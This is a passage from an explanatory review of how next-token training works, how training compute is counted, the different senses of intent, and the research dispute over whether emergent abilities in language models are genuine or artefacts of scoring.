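# Emergent abilities in language models trained only by imitation, and the training compute needed to learn intent from text

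## Next-token training, training FLOPs and the kinds of intent a text can carry

A large language model is a neural network that reads a stretch of text and gives a probability to each item that could come next. Developers train it on an enormous quantity of human writing, adjusting it to give more probability to what the writer actually put next. Nothing in that procedure labels what a writer meant, wanted or believed, yet large models trained this way show some sensitivity to all three. They can favour the meaning a speaker intended over the literal one, or continue a story in keeping with a character's mistaken belief. Researchers call an ability emergent when smaller models lack it and larger ones have it. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) measured scale mostly by the amount of arithmetic used in training.

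### Predicting the next token

A language model processes text as tokens, which are chunks drawn from a fixed vocabulary. A token may be a word, a punctuation mark or a fragment with no meaning of its own. *Understanding Large Language Models* (Keller and Eisenmann, 2026) gives the example of a common tokenizer that splits "unhappiness" into "un", "h" and "appiness" and replaces each piece with a number.

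Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, illustrate prediction with the words "So long and thanks for". Their model gives a probability of 0.44 to "all", 0.33 to "the", 0.15 to "your" and 0.08 to "that". Suppose the training text continues with "all". The loss at that position is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the true token, so it is −ln 0.44, or about 0.82. If the text had continued with "that", the loss would have been −ln 0.08, or about 2.53. A model that gave "all" a probability of 1 would have a loss of zero. After "all", the next true token is "the". The model gives it a probability of 0.77, for a loss of 0.26. The average loss over the two positions is 0.54.

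That average, taken over very many tokens, is the cross-entropy loss, or pre-training loss. Training consists of computing this loss for a batch of text and then slightly changing every parameter (the adjustable numbers in the network) in the direction that lowers it. The largest version of OpenAI's GPT-3 (2020) used batches of 3.2 million tokens. No one has to annotate the text, because the text itself supplies the correct next token. The loss is an average per token, so it depends on how the tokenizer splits the text, and Jurafsky and Martin warn against close comparisons between models with very different tokenizers.

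Next-token training is imitation in a technical sense. In robotics, behaviour cloning means recording an expert and training a system to give high probability to what the expert did in each situation. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (2024) explains that next-token training is behaviour cloning with a logarithmic loss, where the situation is the text so far and the action is the next token. The expert is whoever wrote the text. A prediction scores well only if it gives high probability to the token the human writer wrote. The model isn't rewarded for sentences that are true, kind or persuasive, and it has no goal of its own in the process.

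A known weakness of cloning is that small errors can compound. A self-driving car that copies a human driver can make a small error, land in a position the human never demonstrated, and drift off the road. The same can happen to a language model generating text, because it takes its own earlier output as context. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* attributes this to the difficulty of fitting the data well, not to a fundamental limit of next-token prediction. *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* (2025) finds that when the model cannot represent the writers exactly, better algorithms help, but efficient ones help only up to a point. This drift affects tests that grade a long free answer, but not tests that compare the probabilities a model gives to two ready-made continuations.

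The "expert" that a language model imitates is also made up of many writers, who often disagree with one another. About 60% of GPT-3's training mix came from filtered web pages, 22% from a second collection of web pages gathered by following links, 16% from books and 3% from English Wikipedia (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020, *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*). Andreas (2022), in *Language Models as Agent Models*, stresses that the model gets only the writers' text, with no direct evidence of their mental states.

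The network at the end of this stage is a base model. Given a question, it may continue with an answer or with more questions, as in an exam paper. Post-training turns it into an assistant. Jurafsky and Martin describe how developers first continue training on instructions paired with good responses, then use human preferences between pairs of responses to train the model to produce the preferred kind. For reasoning models, developers add training that rewards solving problems.

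*Imitating Language via Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that training on example responses is also mostly imitation by next-token prediction. But somebody chose those examples to show what users want, and ordinary text doesn't label that information. Evidence about what imitating ordinary text produces therefore has to come from base models.

### Inside a transformer

Almost all current language models are transformers. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the design. The network first turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers (12,288 of them in GPT-3). The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention part, which moves information from one token's position to another's, and a feed-forward part, which transforms the vector at each position separately. A final step converts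 the vector at the last position into a probability for every token in the vocabulary.

Keller and Eisenmann explain attention with the word "bat". Its initial vector might carry features of both the animal and the sports equipment. If "baseball" appears earlier in the passage, attention brings that information to the position of "bat", and the animal features can disappear.

Each layer of a transformer (GPT-3 has 96) adds its result to a running sum, which Elhage and colleagues call the residual stream, so a later layer receives the original token vector plus everything earlier layers added. A transformer with no layers could predict only from the current token, learning for instance that "Obama" often follows "Barack". Information about who is speaking, or what happened two paragraphs back, can reach a prediction only through attention. An inference that takes several steps can use later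 layers to build on the results of earlier ones.

### Counting the arithmetic

A FLOP is a floating-point operation, a single addition or multiplication. Training FLOPs are the total number of these operations used to train a model. A chip's speed is a different quantity, measured in operations per second.

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, derive the usual estimate. To process one token, the network multiplies by each parameter once and adds the result once, which makes about 2 operations per parameter. Training must then work backwards through the network to find how each parameter affected the loss, and this costs about twice as much, another 4 operations. With N parameters and D training tokens, the total C is

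C ≈ 6 × N × D.

GPT-3 has 175 billion parameters, and its training run covered 300 billion tokens:

6 × (1.75 × 10^11) × (3 × 10^11) ≈ 3.15 × 10^23 FLOPs.

For readers who do not use powers of ten: 10^23 is a 1 followed by 23 zeros, and 3.15 × 10^23 is 315 followed by 21 zeros. Adding one to the exponent multiplies the number by ten. A model at 10^24 therefore took ten times the computation of a model at 10^23, and a hundred times that of a model at 10^22. A machine performing 10^15 operations every second would need about ten years to train GPT-3. (Brown and colleagues give 3.14 × 10^23, because they enter the parameter count as 174.6 billion.)

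The formula omits some of the computation in attention, which grows with context length. By Kaplan and colleagues' expressions, the omission is less than 2% for GPT-3, too little to matter when comparing training runs that differ by factors of ten. Counting every parameter causes a larger error for mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token. *ÜberWeb* (2026) counts only the active ones. Trinity Large, for example, has 400 billion parameters but uses 13 billion per token, so training it on 17 trillion tokens took about 1.3 × 10^24 FLOPs.

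Parameter count can also be a poor guide to training compute in ordinary dense models, where every parameter is active. The same table lists Qwen3-4B, which has 4 billion parameters, at 8.6 × 10^23 FLOPs, because its developers trained it on 36 trillion tokens. That is nearly three times GPT-3's compute, with about one forty-fourth of the parameters. A claim that some ability "needs a large model" may therefore be about parameters or about compute, and the two were easier to conflate in 2020 than they are now.

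The estimate 6ND, or six FLOPs per parameter per training token, covers all the training compute of a base model, but post-training adds more. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) applies the same factor of 6 to training on example responses, but counts reinforcement learning separately because the model must also generate the text it learns from.

### Four things called intent

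Researchers use "intent" for several different things, and a model may be sensitive to one of them without being sensitive to the rest.

The narrowest kind of intent is what a speaker means by an utterance. The philosopher Paul Grice analysed this in 1957, and *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language* (2026) summarises his approach as grounding meaning in the speaker's intention to influence an audience's mental states. For example, someone who answers a party invitation with "I have to work" means no without saying so. An unstated meaning like this is called an implicature. A model is sensitive to this implicature if, after the exchange, it gives "she isn't coming" a higher probability than "she is coming". A good test would also change the question. After "Are you getting up early tomorrow?", the same reply means yes, and a model that had merely linked "I have to work" with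 refusal would get it wrong.

Stories involve the beliefs and wants of their characters. The standard test is the false-belief task, which psychologists devised in the 1980s for young children. In one version, Anna leaves her keys in a drawer and goes out, and someone moves them to a shelf while she is away. A model that is sensitive to her beliefs should predict that she will look in the drawer, and switch to the shelf if the story says she watched the move. Belief is not strictly intention, but predicting where Anna will look requires knowing where she thinks the keys are as well as that she wants to find them. Andreas gives a related example about a bowling ball and a leaf dropped in a vacuum chamber. When the prompt called the onlooker, Pat, a physicist, the model had Pat predict that the two would fall at the same rate. When the prompt said Pat had never seen the demonstration, the model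 had Pat expect the ball to land first. The model was text-davinci-002, a post-trained descendant of GPT-3, so the example illustrates the behaviour but cannot show that imitation alone produces it.

A text's author, unlike its characters, is trying to do something with the text as a whole, such as sell, mock, complain or console. The aims of author and character can conflict. When a novelist writes a lie for a swindler, the swindler wants to be believed, but the novelist wants the reader to see through the lie. A model that has learned the author's intent should continue the text in a way that serves the author's purpose, without being given a label for that purpose. It should continue a product review that opens with a grievance towards a low rating, and it should not list a product's faults in an advertisement.

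Another kind of intent is what a user wants the model to do. Ordinary training text contains requests between people, but none from a user to the model. Brown and colleagues nevertheless found that a base model's output can move towards the purpose behind a prompt. One of their tasks, LAMBADA, asks for the last word of a passage. The passage alone doesn't indicate that only one word is wanted, so a base model also assigns probability to longer continuations. GPT-3 scored 76.2% with no examples in the prompt and 86.4% with several worked examples that showed the format. For the smallest model in the family, the same examples lowered accuracy by almost 20%.

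A speaker can mean one thing and need another, even when they say only one word. *The Singleton Fallacy* (2021) gives the example of a person carrying a heavy load who calls out "door!". A helper who takes the load instead of opening the door has misread the utterance but still met the need. A test that scores a model on "intent" without specifying whether that is the meaning or the need will mark that helper right or wrong more or less by chance.

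Behaviour can also understate what a model has learned. Kwon (2026), in *They Infer What You Meant*, studied messages whose sender wanted something either recognised or evaluated. A linear probe, a simple classifier fitted to the network's internal activity, could tell the two apart in all six models and in base checkpoints, but three of the six did not act on the difference by default. So a model may fail a test because it lacks the information, or because the information doesn't affect its output.

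None of this settles whether a model understands anything or has intentions. *The Singleton Fallacy* defends language models against several critics, but argues that a model has no will of its own and that the human operator typically supplies the intent. *Do Language Models' Words Refer?* (2023) leaves the question open. It notes that intending might require consciousness, theory of mind, a representation of oneself or intrinsic goals, and that one could argue that models lack any of these. Andreas claims only that models sometimes form partial representations of the beliefs, desires and intentions of the people who produce or appear in a text, and that these representations affect the text the models generate next, which could be true even of a system with no aims.

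Keller and Eisenmann note that whether language models understand depends partly on how understanding is defined. If it is an ability, a system that passes suitable tests has it, but if it requires the right internal model of the world, a system could pass those tests without understanding. They also reject the common argument that predicting the next token is too simple an objective to produce anything like cognition. They point out that natural selection has equally simple objectives and has produced animals that defend territory and form social bonds. This comparison refutes one argument against understanding in language models, but it is not evidence that they understand.

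## What an emergent ability is, and whether the sudden jumps are real

We can say how much compute it takes to learn intent only if there is some scale at which models start being able to learn it. Researchers disagree about whether abilities appear at a particular scale like this. They also disagree about what "emergent" means, and some of the dispute about jumps comes from using different definitions.

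### What researchers mean by "emergent"

Wei and colleagues call an ability emergent if smaller models lack it, larger models have it, and nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller models. On a graph of score against training compute, the curve stays near the level of random guessing and then, past some scale, rises well above it. An ability could meet the first two conditions but not the third if it appeared gradually enough to be predicted.

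Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, define emergent abilities by pre-training loss instead of scale. An ability is emergent if models with higher loss lack it and models with lower loss have it. They use loss because compute alone doesn't determine how much a model has learned. Two models trained with the same number of FLOPs can end up with different losses if those FLOPs are divided differently between parameters and training tokens. Under this definition, a single model can gain an emergent ability partway through training.

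Some researchers use the term much more loosely, calling an ability emergent if nobody explicitly trained the model to have it. Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell (2025), in *Large Language Models and Emergence*, found this usage in work on analogies, legal reasoning and numeracy. By that standard, anything a base model learns about intent is emergent, but so are basic skills such as using commas. The definition also depends heavily on what counts as explicit training. Novels routinely state what their characters want and believe, so a model trained on novels has seen many relevant examples, even though nobody chose them for that purpose.

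Krakauer and colleagues want to reserve "emergent" for a stricter meaning taken from complexity science, the study of how systems with many interacting parts behave. In one of their examples, a few bulk quantities such as mass and pressure are enough to predict what a fluid will do, without tracking the position and momentum of every molecule. A system is emergent in this sense when its parts have become organised, suddenly or gradually, so that a short description can predict its behaviour without the microscopic detail.

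A test score is therefore never enough to show emergence in a language model. Researchers would have to look inside the network and find a small set of internal variables that explains the behaviour without reference to individual weights. Krakauer and colleagues require this because training adjusts every parameter separately, using an enormous body of human knowledge. They call this "knowledge-in" emergence, in contrast to the "knowledge-out" kind, where simple identical parts such as molecules produce complex structure. The text could have more or less programmed in what looks like new organisation in a language model. One candidate they discuss is a transformer that learned only from legal moves in the board game Othello and formed an internal representation of the board. They are unsure whether it qualifies, because another study described the representation as a large bag of heuristics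 and there was only weak evidence that the network used it to predict moves.

Havlík (2025), in *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?*, argues that an ability such as recognising cats is spread across a network's weights and belongs to no single neuron. Havlík takes this as a reason to treat the ability as an emergent property of the whole network, and thinks disputes about metrics and loss thresholds miss the point. That may be right about what kind of thing an ability is, but a tiny network's abilities are also spread across its weights, so we can't use this argument to find the scale at which an ability appears.

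Suppose a base model correctly predicts where Anna will look for her keys after someone has moved them. Wei and colleagues would call this ability emergent if smaller models get the answer wrong, and Du and colleagues would if models with higher loss get it wrong. In the loose usage, it is emergent without any further test. Krakauer and colleagues would ask whether the network has an internal variable for where Anna thinks the keys are, and whether the prediction depends on it. We can get a figure for the training compute the ability needs only from definitions that compare models.

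### The thresholds of 2022

Wei and colleagues gathered results from OpenAI's GPT-3, Google's LaMDA and PaLM, and DeepMind's Gopher and Chinchilla. The table lists some of the tests on which they found a jump and, for each, the smallest model that did clearly better than chance. In each case the prompt contained one or more worked examples.

| Test | Smallest model above chance | Parameters | Training FLOPs |
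|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity classification | Gopher | 7.1 billion | 1.3 × 10^22 |
| 3-digit addition and subtraction | GPT-3 | 13 billion | 2.3 × 10^22 |
| 4- to 5-digit addition and subtraction | GPT-3 | 175 billion | 3.1 × 10^23 |
| MMLU, average of 57 subjects | GPT-3 | 175 billion | 3.1 × 10^23 |
| MMLU, 30 subjects | Chinchilla | 70 billion | 5.0 × 10^23 |
| TruthfulQA | Gopher | 280 billion | 5.0 × 10^23 |
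| Word in Context | PaLM | 540 billion | 2.5 × 10^24 |

MMLU is a collection of multiple-choice exam questions in subjects from mathematics to law, with four options each. TruthfulQA measures whether a model answers questions truthfully. Word in Context comes closest to testing intent, because the model must judge whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. For example, "bank" has different meanings in "the bank of the river" and "the bank lent her money".

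GPT-3 and Chinchilla did no better than guessing on Word in Context with one example in the prompt, even at about 5 × 10^23 FLOPs. GPT-3's developers suspected that the architecture or the training objective was the cause, and suggested training a model of similar size that reads in both directions. Then PaLM, another left-to-right model, beat chance at 2.5 × 10^24 FLOPs. The apparent defect of next-token training went away with more training of the same kind. A base model's failure on a test of intent is therefore weak evidence about what larger base models can learn.

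The thresholds are given to decimal places but are much less exact than that, because the models tested were far apart in size. On Word in Context, the jump came between PaLM's 62-billion-parameter version, trained with about 2.9 × 10^23 FLOPs, and its 540-billion-parameter version, which used nearly nine times as much compute. On MMLU, models trained with around 10^22 FLOPs did no better than guessing, while those that did better used thirty to fifty times as much, or 3–5 × 10^23. The true threshold for those model families could lie anywhere in between.

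A model can do better than chance and still get most answers wrong. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci, 2025) reports accuracies on three-digit addition of 1% for a model with 6 billion parameters, 8% for one with 13 billion and 80% for one with 175 billion. The table gives the compute for the 13-billion model. If the threshold were instead set at the 175-billion model, which got most sums right, it would be more than ten times higher.

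Wei and colleagues wrote that the scale at which an ability first appears "is not an immutable property of the ability" and that better data could lower it. In their examples, LaMDA needed about 10^23 FLOPs to begin doing arithmetic that GPT-3 began doing at 2 × 10^22. No version of GPT-3 beat chance on TruthfulQA, but its creators had picked questions that GPT-3 models got wrong. Du and colleagues add that LLaMA-13B, an open model from Meta, later outscored the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 on MMLU with less compute because it was trained on more tokens and better-filtered text.

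### How a scoring rule can make a jump

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that many of these jumps come from how researchers score the answers. Suppose a sum has a five-digit answer, and a model gets each digit right with probability p, independently of the others. The model then gets the whole answer right with probability p^5.

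| Chance that each digit is right (p) | Chance that the whole answer is right (p^5) | Average number of wrong digits |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.2% | 3.5 |
| 0.6 | 8% | 2.0 |
| 0.8 | 33% | 1.0 |
| 0.9 | 59% | 0.5 |
| 0.99 | 95% | 0.05 |

If each row is a larger model than the one above it, a researcher who counts only fully correct answers will see accuracy stay near zero and then climb steeply, while one who counts wrong digits will see improvement from each row to the next. Between p = 0.6 and p = 0.9, per-digit accuracy rises by half, while whole-answer accuracy rises more than sevenfold.

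A small test makes the effect worse. The model with p = 0.3 gets about one answer in 400 right, so on a test of 100 sums it would probably score zero and appear unable to add.

More generally, scaling laws describe how a model's loss falls smoothly as the model grows. A token with loss ℓ has probability e^−ℓ, so the probability of each token rises smoothly too. Under exact-match scoring, the probability of a correct answer is that token probability raised to the power of the answer's length, so the rise looks more sudden for longer answers.

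The real figures for three-digit addition fit this quite well. If the answers have three digits and the errors are independent, whole-answer accuracies of 1%, 8% and 80% correspond to digit accuracies of about 22%, 43% and 93%. Digit accuracy rises 22 points over roughly one doubling in model size, then 50 points over nearly four doublings. I see no sudden acceleration in these figures, although three models is a very small sample and errors in neighbouring digits are surely not independent.

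The problem is sharper in multiple-choice tests. A model scores 1 on a question if it gives the correct option the highest probability, and 0 otherwise. With two options, raising the correct option's probability from 0.2 to 0.45 leaves the score at 0, but raising it further to 0.55 changes the score to 1. Many tests of intent use this format, with an intended meaning and a literal one as the options. Averaging over many questions should smooth out the jumps, unless the probability of the correct option passes 0.5 on many of them at about the same scale.

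Schaeffer and colleagues tested the idea on answers to two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition problems from four models in the GPT-3 and InstructGPT family, which includes post-trained models. Performance on the longer answers jumped when they marked whole answers as right or wrong, but improved smoothly when they marked the same answers by token edit distance, the number of tokens one would have to change to correct the answer. They also generated extra test questions, on which even the smallest model got whole answers right more often than chance.

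They then turned to BIG-Bench, a public collection of more than 200 tests. Of its 39 preferred metrics, at most 5 showed any sign of emergence, and more than 92% of the hand-labelled emergent abilities appeared under just two of them, exact match and multiple-choice grading. They rescored LaMDA on some of the multiple-choice tasks where its score had jumped, using the Brier score, which measures the squared error in the probabilities a model gives to the options. The jumps disappeared. Finally, they deliberately produced jumps in other kinds of networks. An image network whose reconstruction error fell smoothly with size seemed to gain an ability suddenly when they counted only the images with an error below a chosen cutoff.

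Wei and colleagues had already noticed that on six BIG-Bench tasks, the loss on the correct answer fell with scale even while accuracy stayed near chance. They didn't think this settled the matter, because it didn't let them predict the scale at which accuracy would rise sharply.

Berti and colleagues object that token edit distance is a poor measure of arithmetic. If the right answer is 9724 and the model gives 2724, only one token may be wrong, but the answer is off by 7,000. This is a good reason not to trust the model's arithmetic, but a weaker reply to Schaeffer and colleagues, who claim that the underlying probabilities change smoothly, regardless of how useful the answers are. Berti and colleagues also point to translation from French, where scores jumped under BLEU, a metric that gives partial credit for matching runs of words. But an appendix by Schaeffer and colleagues shows that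 BLEU itself falls sharply when the error rate on single tokens rises slightly, so a jump under BLEU is weak evidence that the underlying ability jumped.

Berti and colleagues make a different criticism that is harder to dismiss. In their survey of BIG-Bench, Schaeffer and colleagues relied partly on an "emergence score", which divides the total range of a model family's results by the typical step between one model size and the next. They required a score above 100. Four models with accuracies of 5%, 10%, 20% and 90% would score only 8.5, even though most people would call the rise from 20% to 90% a jump.

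Schaeffer and colleagues left open the possibility that language models have emergent abilities. They wrote that some published cases appear to be mirages, that they could not access several of the models concerned because these were private, and that the best metric may depend on what people care about. If a task is worthless unless every step is right, the jump in usefulness is real even when nothing changes suddenly inside the model. Their argument undermines the inference from a sudden rise in the score to a sudden change in the network. When testing for intent, it is safer to measure the probabilities a model gives to the intended and literal readings as well as how often it chooses the intended one.

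### Loss thresholds that survive a change of metric

Du and colleagues provided the most direct evidence against the idea that the jumps come only from how the tests are scored. They trained three models from scratch, with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters, on the same mixture of English and Chinese text with the same tokenizer. The two smaller models read 3 trillion tokens and the largest read 2.5 trillion, so the 6ND rule puts their training compute at about 2.7 × 10^22, 1.1 × 10^23 and 4.8 × 10^23 FLOPs. They saved a checkpoint roughly every 43 billion tokens and ran twelve tests on each one, which gave them dozens of points along each curve. The studies of 2022 often had only a handful of models.

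The three models' scores fell on the same curve when plotted against loss. A small model trained on a lot of text and a large model trained on less got about the same scores if their losses were equal. Another 28 models, with 300 million to 6 billion parameters and up to 500 billion training tokens, followed the same pattern.

On eight of the twelve tests, scores improved from the start as loss fell. The other four were MMLU, a Chinese exam collection called C-Eval, a set of school mathematics problems called GSM8K, and a Chinese translation of GSM8K. Scores on these stayed at the level of guessing until the loss fell to about 2.2, and none of the 28 smaller models scored clearly above that level. The curve bends there and then rises gradually, so "jump" is a slightly misleading word. But if Schaeffer and colleagues' explanation is right, there should be no bend once the metric is continuous,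 and Du and colleagues checked this on MMLU and C-Eval.

Du and colleagues used two continuous measures. The probability the model gave to the correct option showed the same bend. The Brier score, where lower is better, fell before the threshold because the models were becoming less confident in bad guesses. But it was still no better than 0.75, the score a model gets on a four-option question by giving every option a probability of 0.25. Some of the smooth improvement that Schaeffer and colleagues found in LaMDA's Brier score could have the same cause.

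Du and colleagues used continuous scoring only for MMLU and C-Eval; they marked the mathematics problems right or wrong. The figure of 2.2 applies to one corpus and one tokenizer, so another laboratory can't use it to infer what its own model can do from its loss. Scores also tracked loss in the open LLaMA and Pythia models, except early in the training of the largest LLaMA, but the study didn't cover mixture-of-experts models or networks other than transformers. The number of FLOPs needed to reach a given loss also depends on how a developer divides the compute between parameters and data.

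None of the twelve tests was designed to measure intent. The closest are probably HellaSwag, which tests whether a model can predict what is likely to happen next in an everyday scene, and WinoGrande, which tests whether it can tell whom or what a pronoun refers to. Scores on both rose steadily from the start, with no threshold. Du and colleagues think the exams and mathematics problems differ because they are harder, requiring more knowledge or more steps. If so, there is no reason to expect a single threshold for intent. Models might learn to interpret simple pronouns early and gradually, but make harder inferences about a speaker only at a lower loss.

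Work on much smaller models agrees with the general picture. *Decomposing Prediction Mechanisms for In-Context Recall* (2025) describes models that learned to recall and continue earlier sequences from their context. Larger models learned this from fewer training examples, but models of every size made the transition at about the same loss. Two closely related abilities had different loss thresholds, about 0.065 and slightly above 0.1.

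Equal loss doesn't always mean equal ability. Berti and colleagues cite work by Elhady and colleagues (2025) in which two models with matching perplexity, a measure computed directly from loss, differed dramatically in their emergent abilities when the kind of text changed. Loss is an average over all tokens, and very few tokens in ordinary text depend on what a character believes, so a model could improve at predicting those tokens while its overall loss hardly changed. Berti and colleagues also describe a study by Gu and colleagues (2025), who mixed invented biographies into web text. Below a certain proportion of biographies, a model of a given size memorised almost none of the facts, even after training on each one thousands of times. The transition appeared in the loss on the biographies, which is a continuous measure, so the way answers are marked can't explain it.

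### Luck between training runs

Most scaling curves contain one model at each size. Large training runs are expensive, and few developers repeat them. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) repeated training runs of small models with different random seeds. The seed is the number that sets a model's starting parameters and the order of its training data.

In one experiment, researchers trained 200 small transformers at each size to add numbers of up to 35 digits, then tested them on 40-digit numbers. At many sizes, most runs either did well or failed, with few in between. As the models grew, the proportion of successful runs rose gradually, but the most common result switched abruptly from failure to success. A researcher who trains one model at each size will tend to see the most common result, and may report a sharp threshold even though the chance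 of success changed smoothly. With different random seeds, the same researcher could have found a fairly straight line.

There was also a real minimum size. In these tests, no run succeeded until the models had at least three layers, or two attention heads per layer when Zhao and colleagues varied width instead. Most runs still failed until the models were much larger, so a model can be large enough to learn something and still fail to learn it.

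To get closer to real language models, Zhao and colleagues took Qwen2.5-0.5B, an open base model with half a billion parameters, and reset its last attention layer and output layer to random values. They did this 80 times and trained each copy further on news articles mixed with MMLU questions. When MMLU made up 5% of the mixture, nearly every copy scored close to zero because it couldn't produce an answer in the required form. At 10%, the copies split into two groups, one still near zero and one at or above the 25% expected from guessing. At 20% and above, all of them scored at least 25%. Copies of the 1.5-billion-parameter version reached that level consistently when MMLU made up 10% of the mixture.

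The split also appeared in the loss on the correct answers, so the metric had not created it. The general training losses of the 80 copies, however, formed a smooth distribution with a single peak. This suggests that pre-training loss alone may not predict abilities well, at least close to a threshold. But resetting one part of a finished model only approximates training from scratch, and much of the difference between the groups was in how well they followed the multiple-choice format. A base model could likewise fail a multiple-choice test of implicature because of the format, even if it understands what the speaker means.

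A grammar experiment shows more clearly that models can learn different things from the same text. Zhao and colleagues trained small transformers to turn statements into questions, using example questions that fitted two rules. The correct English rule moves the main auxiliary, so "The man who can sing will leave" becomes "Will the man who can sing leave?". A cruder rule moves the first auxiliary, which gives "Can the man who sing will leave?". With three layers, most models applied neither rule consistently and scored about 70%. With six layers, most scored 100% on new sentences, but some scored 0% because they consistently applied the crude rule.

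In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (June 2026), Baherwani, Chen and colleagues studied when in training an ability appears and what changes inside the network at that moment. They used Pythia, a family of open base models with many saved checkpoints, at five sizes from 14 million to 410 million parameters, with ten seeds at each size. One task was to notice that a string in the prompt was repeating and predict its next token. Some of the smallest models never learned to do this, but all ten models at each of 160 million and 410 million parameters did. Models of the same size learned it at quite different points in training depending on the seed, though larger models learned it earlier on average.

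The probability of the right token stayed very low and then rose sharply between one checkpoint and the next. This is a continuous measure on a single token, so neither pass-or-fail scoring nor the length of the answer can explain the jump. At the same point, certain attention heads (the parallel units that make up the attention part of a layer) went from attending almost evenly to concentrating on a few useful earlier tokens. In the repetition task, one head learned to look at the previous token and another to find the token to copy.

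To test whether this change was the cause, Baherwani and colleagues took the last checkpoint before the jump and replaced only the attention patterns of up to 16 heads with those from the checkpoint after it. The older model could then do most of what the newer one could. So it had already learned how to use the information, but not where in the text to find it. The same held for two pattern-completion tasks and for indirect object identification, which means continuing a sentence such as "Tom and Anna sat down, and Tom passed the salt to" with "Anna".

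Baherwani and colleagues used artificial tasks to investigate why such patterns take so long to learn. In one, each output bit depended on certain bits of an earlier string. With 8 input bits, the model could learn any such pattern. With 32, it made almost no progress in 10,000 training steps except on the simplest patterns, where each output depended on a single bit or on all of them. In another task, the relevant cells were always close together, but the model still went longer without progress when the inputs were longer. When the researchers nudged the model's attention towards the correct cells, those periods almost vanished. More attention heads also helped, probably because each head is another chance of finding the right pattern. If this carries over to intent, inferences that depend on a few words a long way back should appear later than ones that depend on the previous sentence.

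No one knows whether it does carry over, since the Pythia models in the study all had fewer than a billion parameters and the tasks were elementary. Still, this is about as close as anyone has come to connecting a jump in behaviour with a change of mechanism, which is roughly the kind of evidence Krakauer and colleagues ask for. On the wider dispute, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the internal workings of models, similarly concludes that the choice of metric explains some reported jumps but not all, since sharp transitions also appear in continuous metrics, in losses on single examples and in internal representations during one training run. It is still unclear which changes in behaviour reflect a real change of mechanism.

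Averaging across models can also hide sudden jumps. Berti and colleagues describe a study by Sun and Wang (2025) of several thousand models from a public leaderboard, which found no sharp transition on any of twelve benchmarks. The leaderboard mixed models that differed in their training data and post-training. If each kind of model improves abruptly but at a different scale, their pooled results will form a gradual curve.

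### Whether it is all in-context learning

In *Are Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models Just In-Context Learning?*, Lu and colleagues (2024) argued that so-called emergent abilities mostly reflect instruction tuning and in-context learning, which is learning from examples in the prompt. According to Berti and colleagues, the study tested models from the GPT-3, T5, LLaMA and Falcon families on 22 tasks. Without examples in the prompt, the models did only slightly better than guessing, and just two tasks showed emergence. One tested knowledge of Hinduism, which a model can memorise, and the other tested the grammar of nonsense words. Lu and colleagues concluded that in-context learning is essential to the other abilities, and that instruction tuning improves performance without producing genuine reasoning.

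Some of the evidence already described fits this. Every test in the table of 2022 thresholds used examples in the prompt, as did all four tests on which Du and colleagues found a threshold. The jump on MMLU also seems to depend at least partly on learning the multiple-choice format, which examples can demonstrate.

But examples in the prompt don't explain all of Du and colleagues' results. Scores on several tests that used examples, such as reading comprehension and general-knowledge questions, improved smoothly from the start, so examples don't by themselves create a threshold. Scores on HellaSwag and WinoGrande, which used no examples, also improved steadily. Instruction tuning can't explain these results, because the models were base models. The smooth results don't contradict what Lu and colleagues said about emergence, because no ability emerged suddenly. They do show that a model trained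 only to imitate text can work out what a pronoun refers to, or what is likely to happen next, without examples of the task in the prompt.

Berti and colleagues doubt that Lu and colleagues' findings still apply, given how far models have advanced, and they cite high scores by OpenAI's o3, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1. Those scores are good evidence that later systems can reason through hard problems. But all three models had extensive post-training, so their scores provide almost no evidence about what base models can do without examples, which is the part of the claim that matters for imitation.

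The effect of instruction tuning also depends on scale. In results collected by Wei and colleagues, one form of it made models trained with 7 × 10^21 FLOPs or less worse, and helped only at about 10^23. Other researchers soon got it to work on smaller models of a different design, so this threshold moved like the others. Even so, the same tuning had opposite effects on different models, which suggests that it relied on something the larger models had already learned.

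In-context learning comes from next-token training. Text is full of lists, tables, repeated phrases and worked exercises, and a model that can pick up a pattern and continue it will predict such text better. Induction heads are a simple mechanism for this. They find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy what came after it. Baherwani and colleagues saw similar copying patterns appear in models trained only to predict text. So if Lu and colleagues are right, imitation still produces the ability, but through a general skill at continuing patterns.

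That would change how to interpret a test of intent. Suppose a base model picks the intended meaning of "I have to work" only after seeing five solved examples. It may already have been able to interpret such remarks and needed the examples to learn what kind of answer the test required. It may equally have learned to choose the less literal option, which was correct in all five examples. Adding examples in which the literal meaning is correct would help distinguish these explanations. So would removing the examples and comparing the probabilities the model gives to the two readings as plain continuations of the story.

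## Why predicting text rewards inferring the writer's beliefs and goals

A model trained only to imitate text can learn about a writer's intent only if that intent affects which word comes next, as it often does. A reviewer who writes "The strap broke on the second day" is more likely to demand a refund than to recommend the bag, so a model that infers the reviewer is complaining will better predict the rest of the review. Next-token training favours such inferences because they lower the model's loss.

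### From a writer's mind to the next word

Andreas describes the process with the belief-desire-intention model, a general account of how agents act that goes back to work by the philosopher Michael Bratman in 1987. Applied to writing, it has three steps:

1. A writer has beliefs B about how the world is and desires D about how it should be.
2. From these, the writer forms an intention I to communicate something.
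3. The writer puts the intention into words, producing a text U.

The training corpus contains only U. The probability of a text is therefore a sum over every state of mind that could have produced it:

p(U) = Σ p(B, D) × p(I | B, D) × p(U | I).

A language model estimates p(U) without seeing any of the terms on the right. If s stands for the writer's whole state of mind, the probability of the next word is

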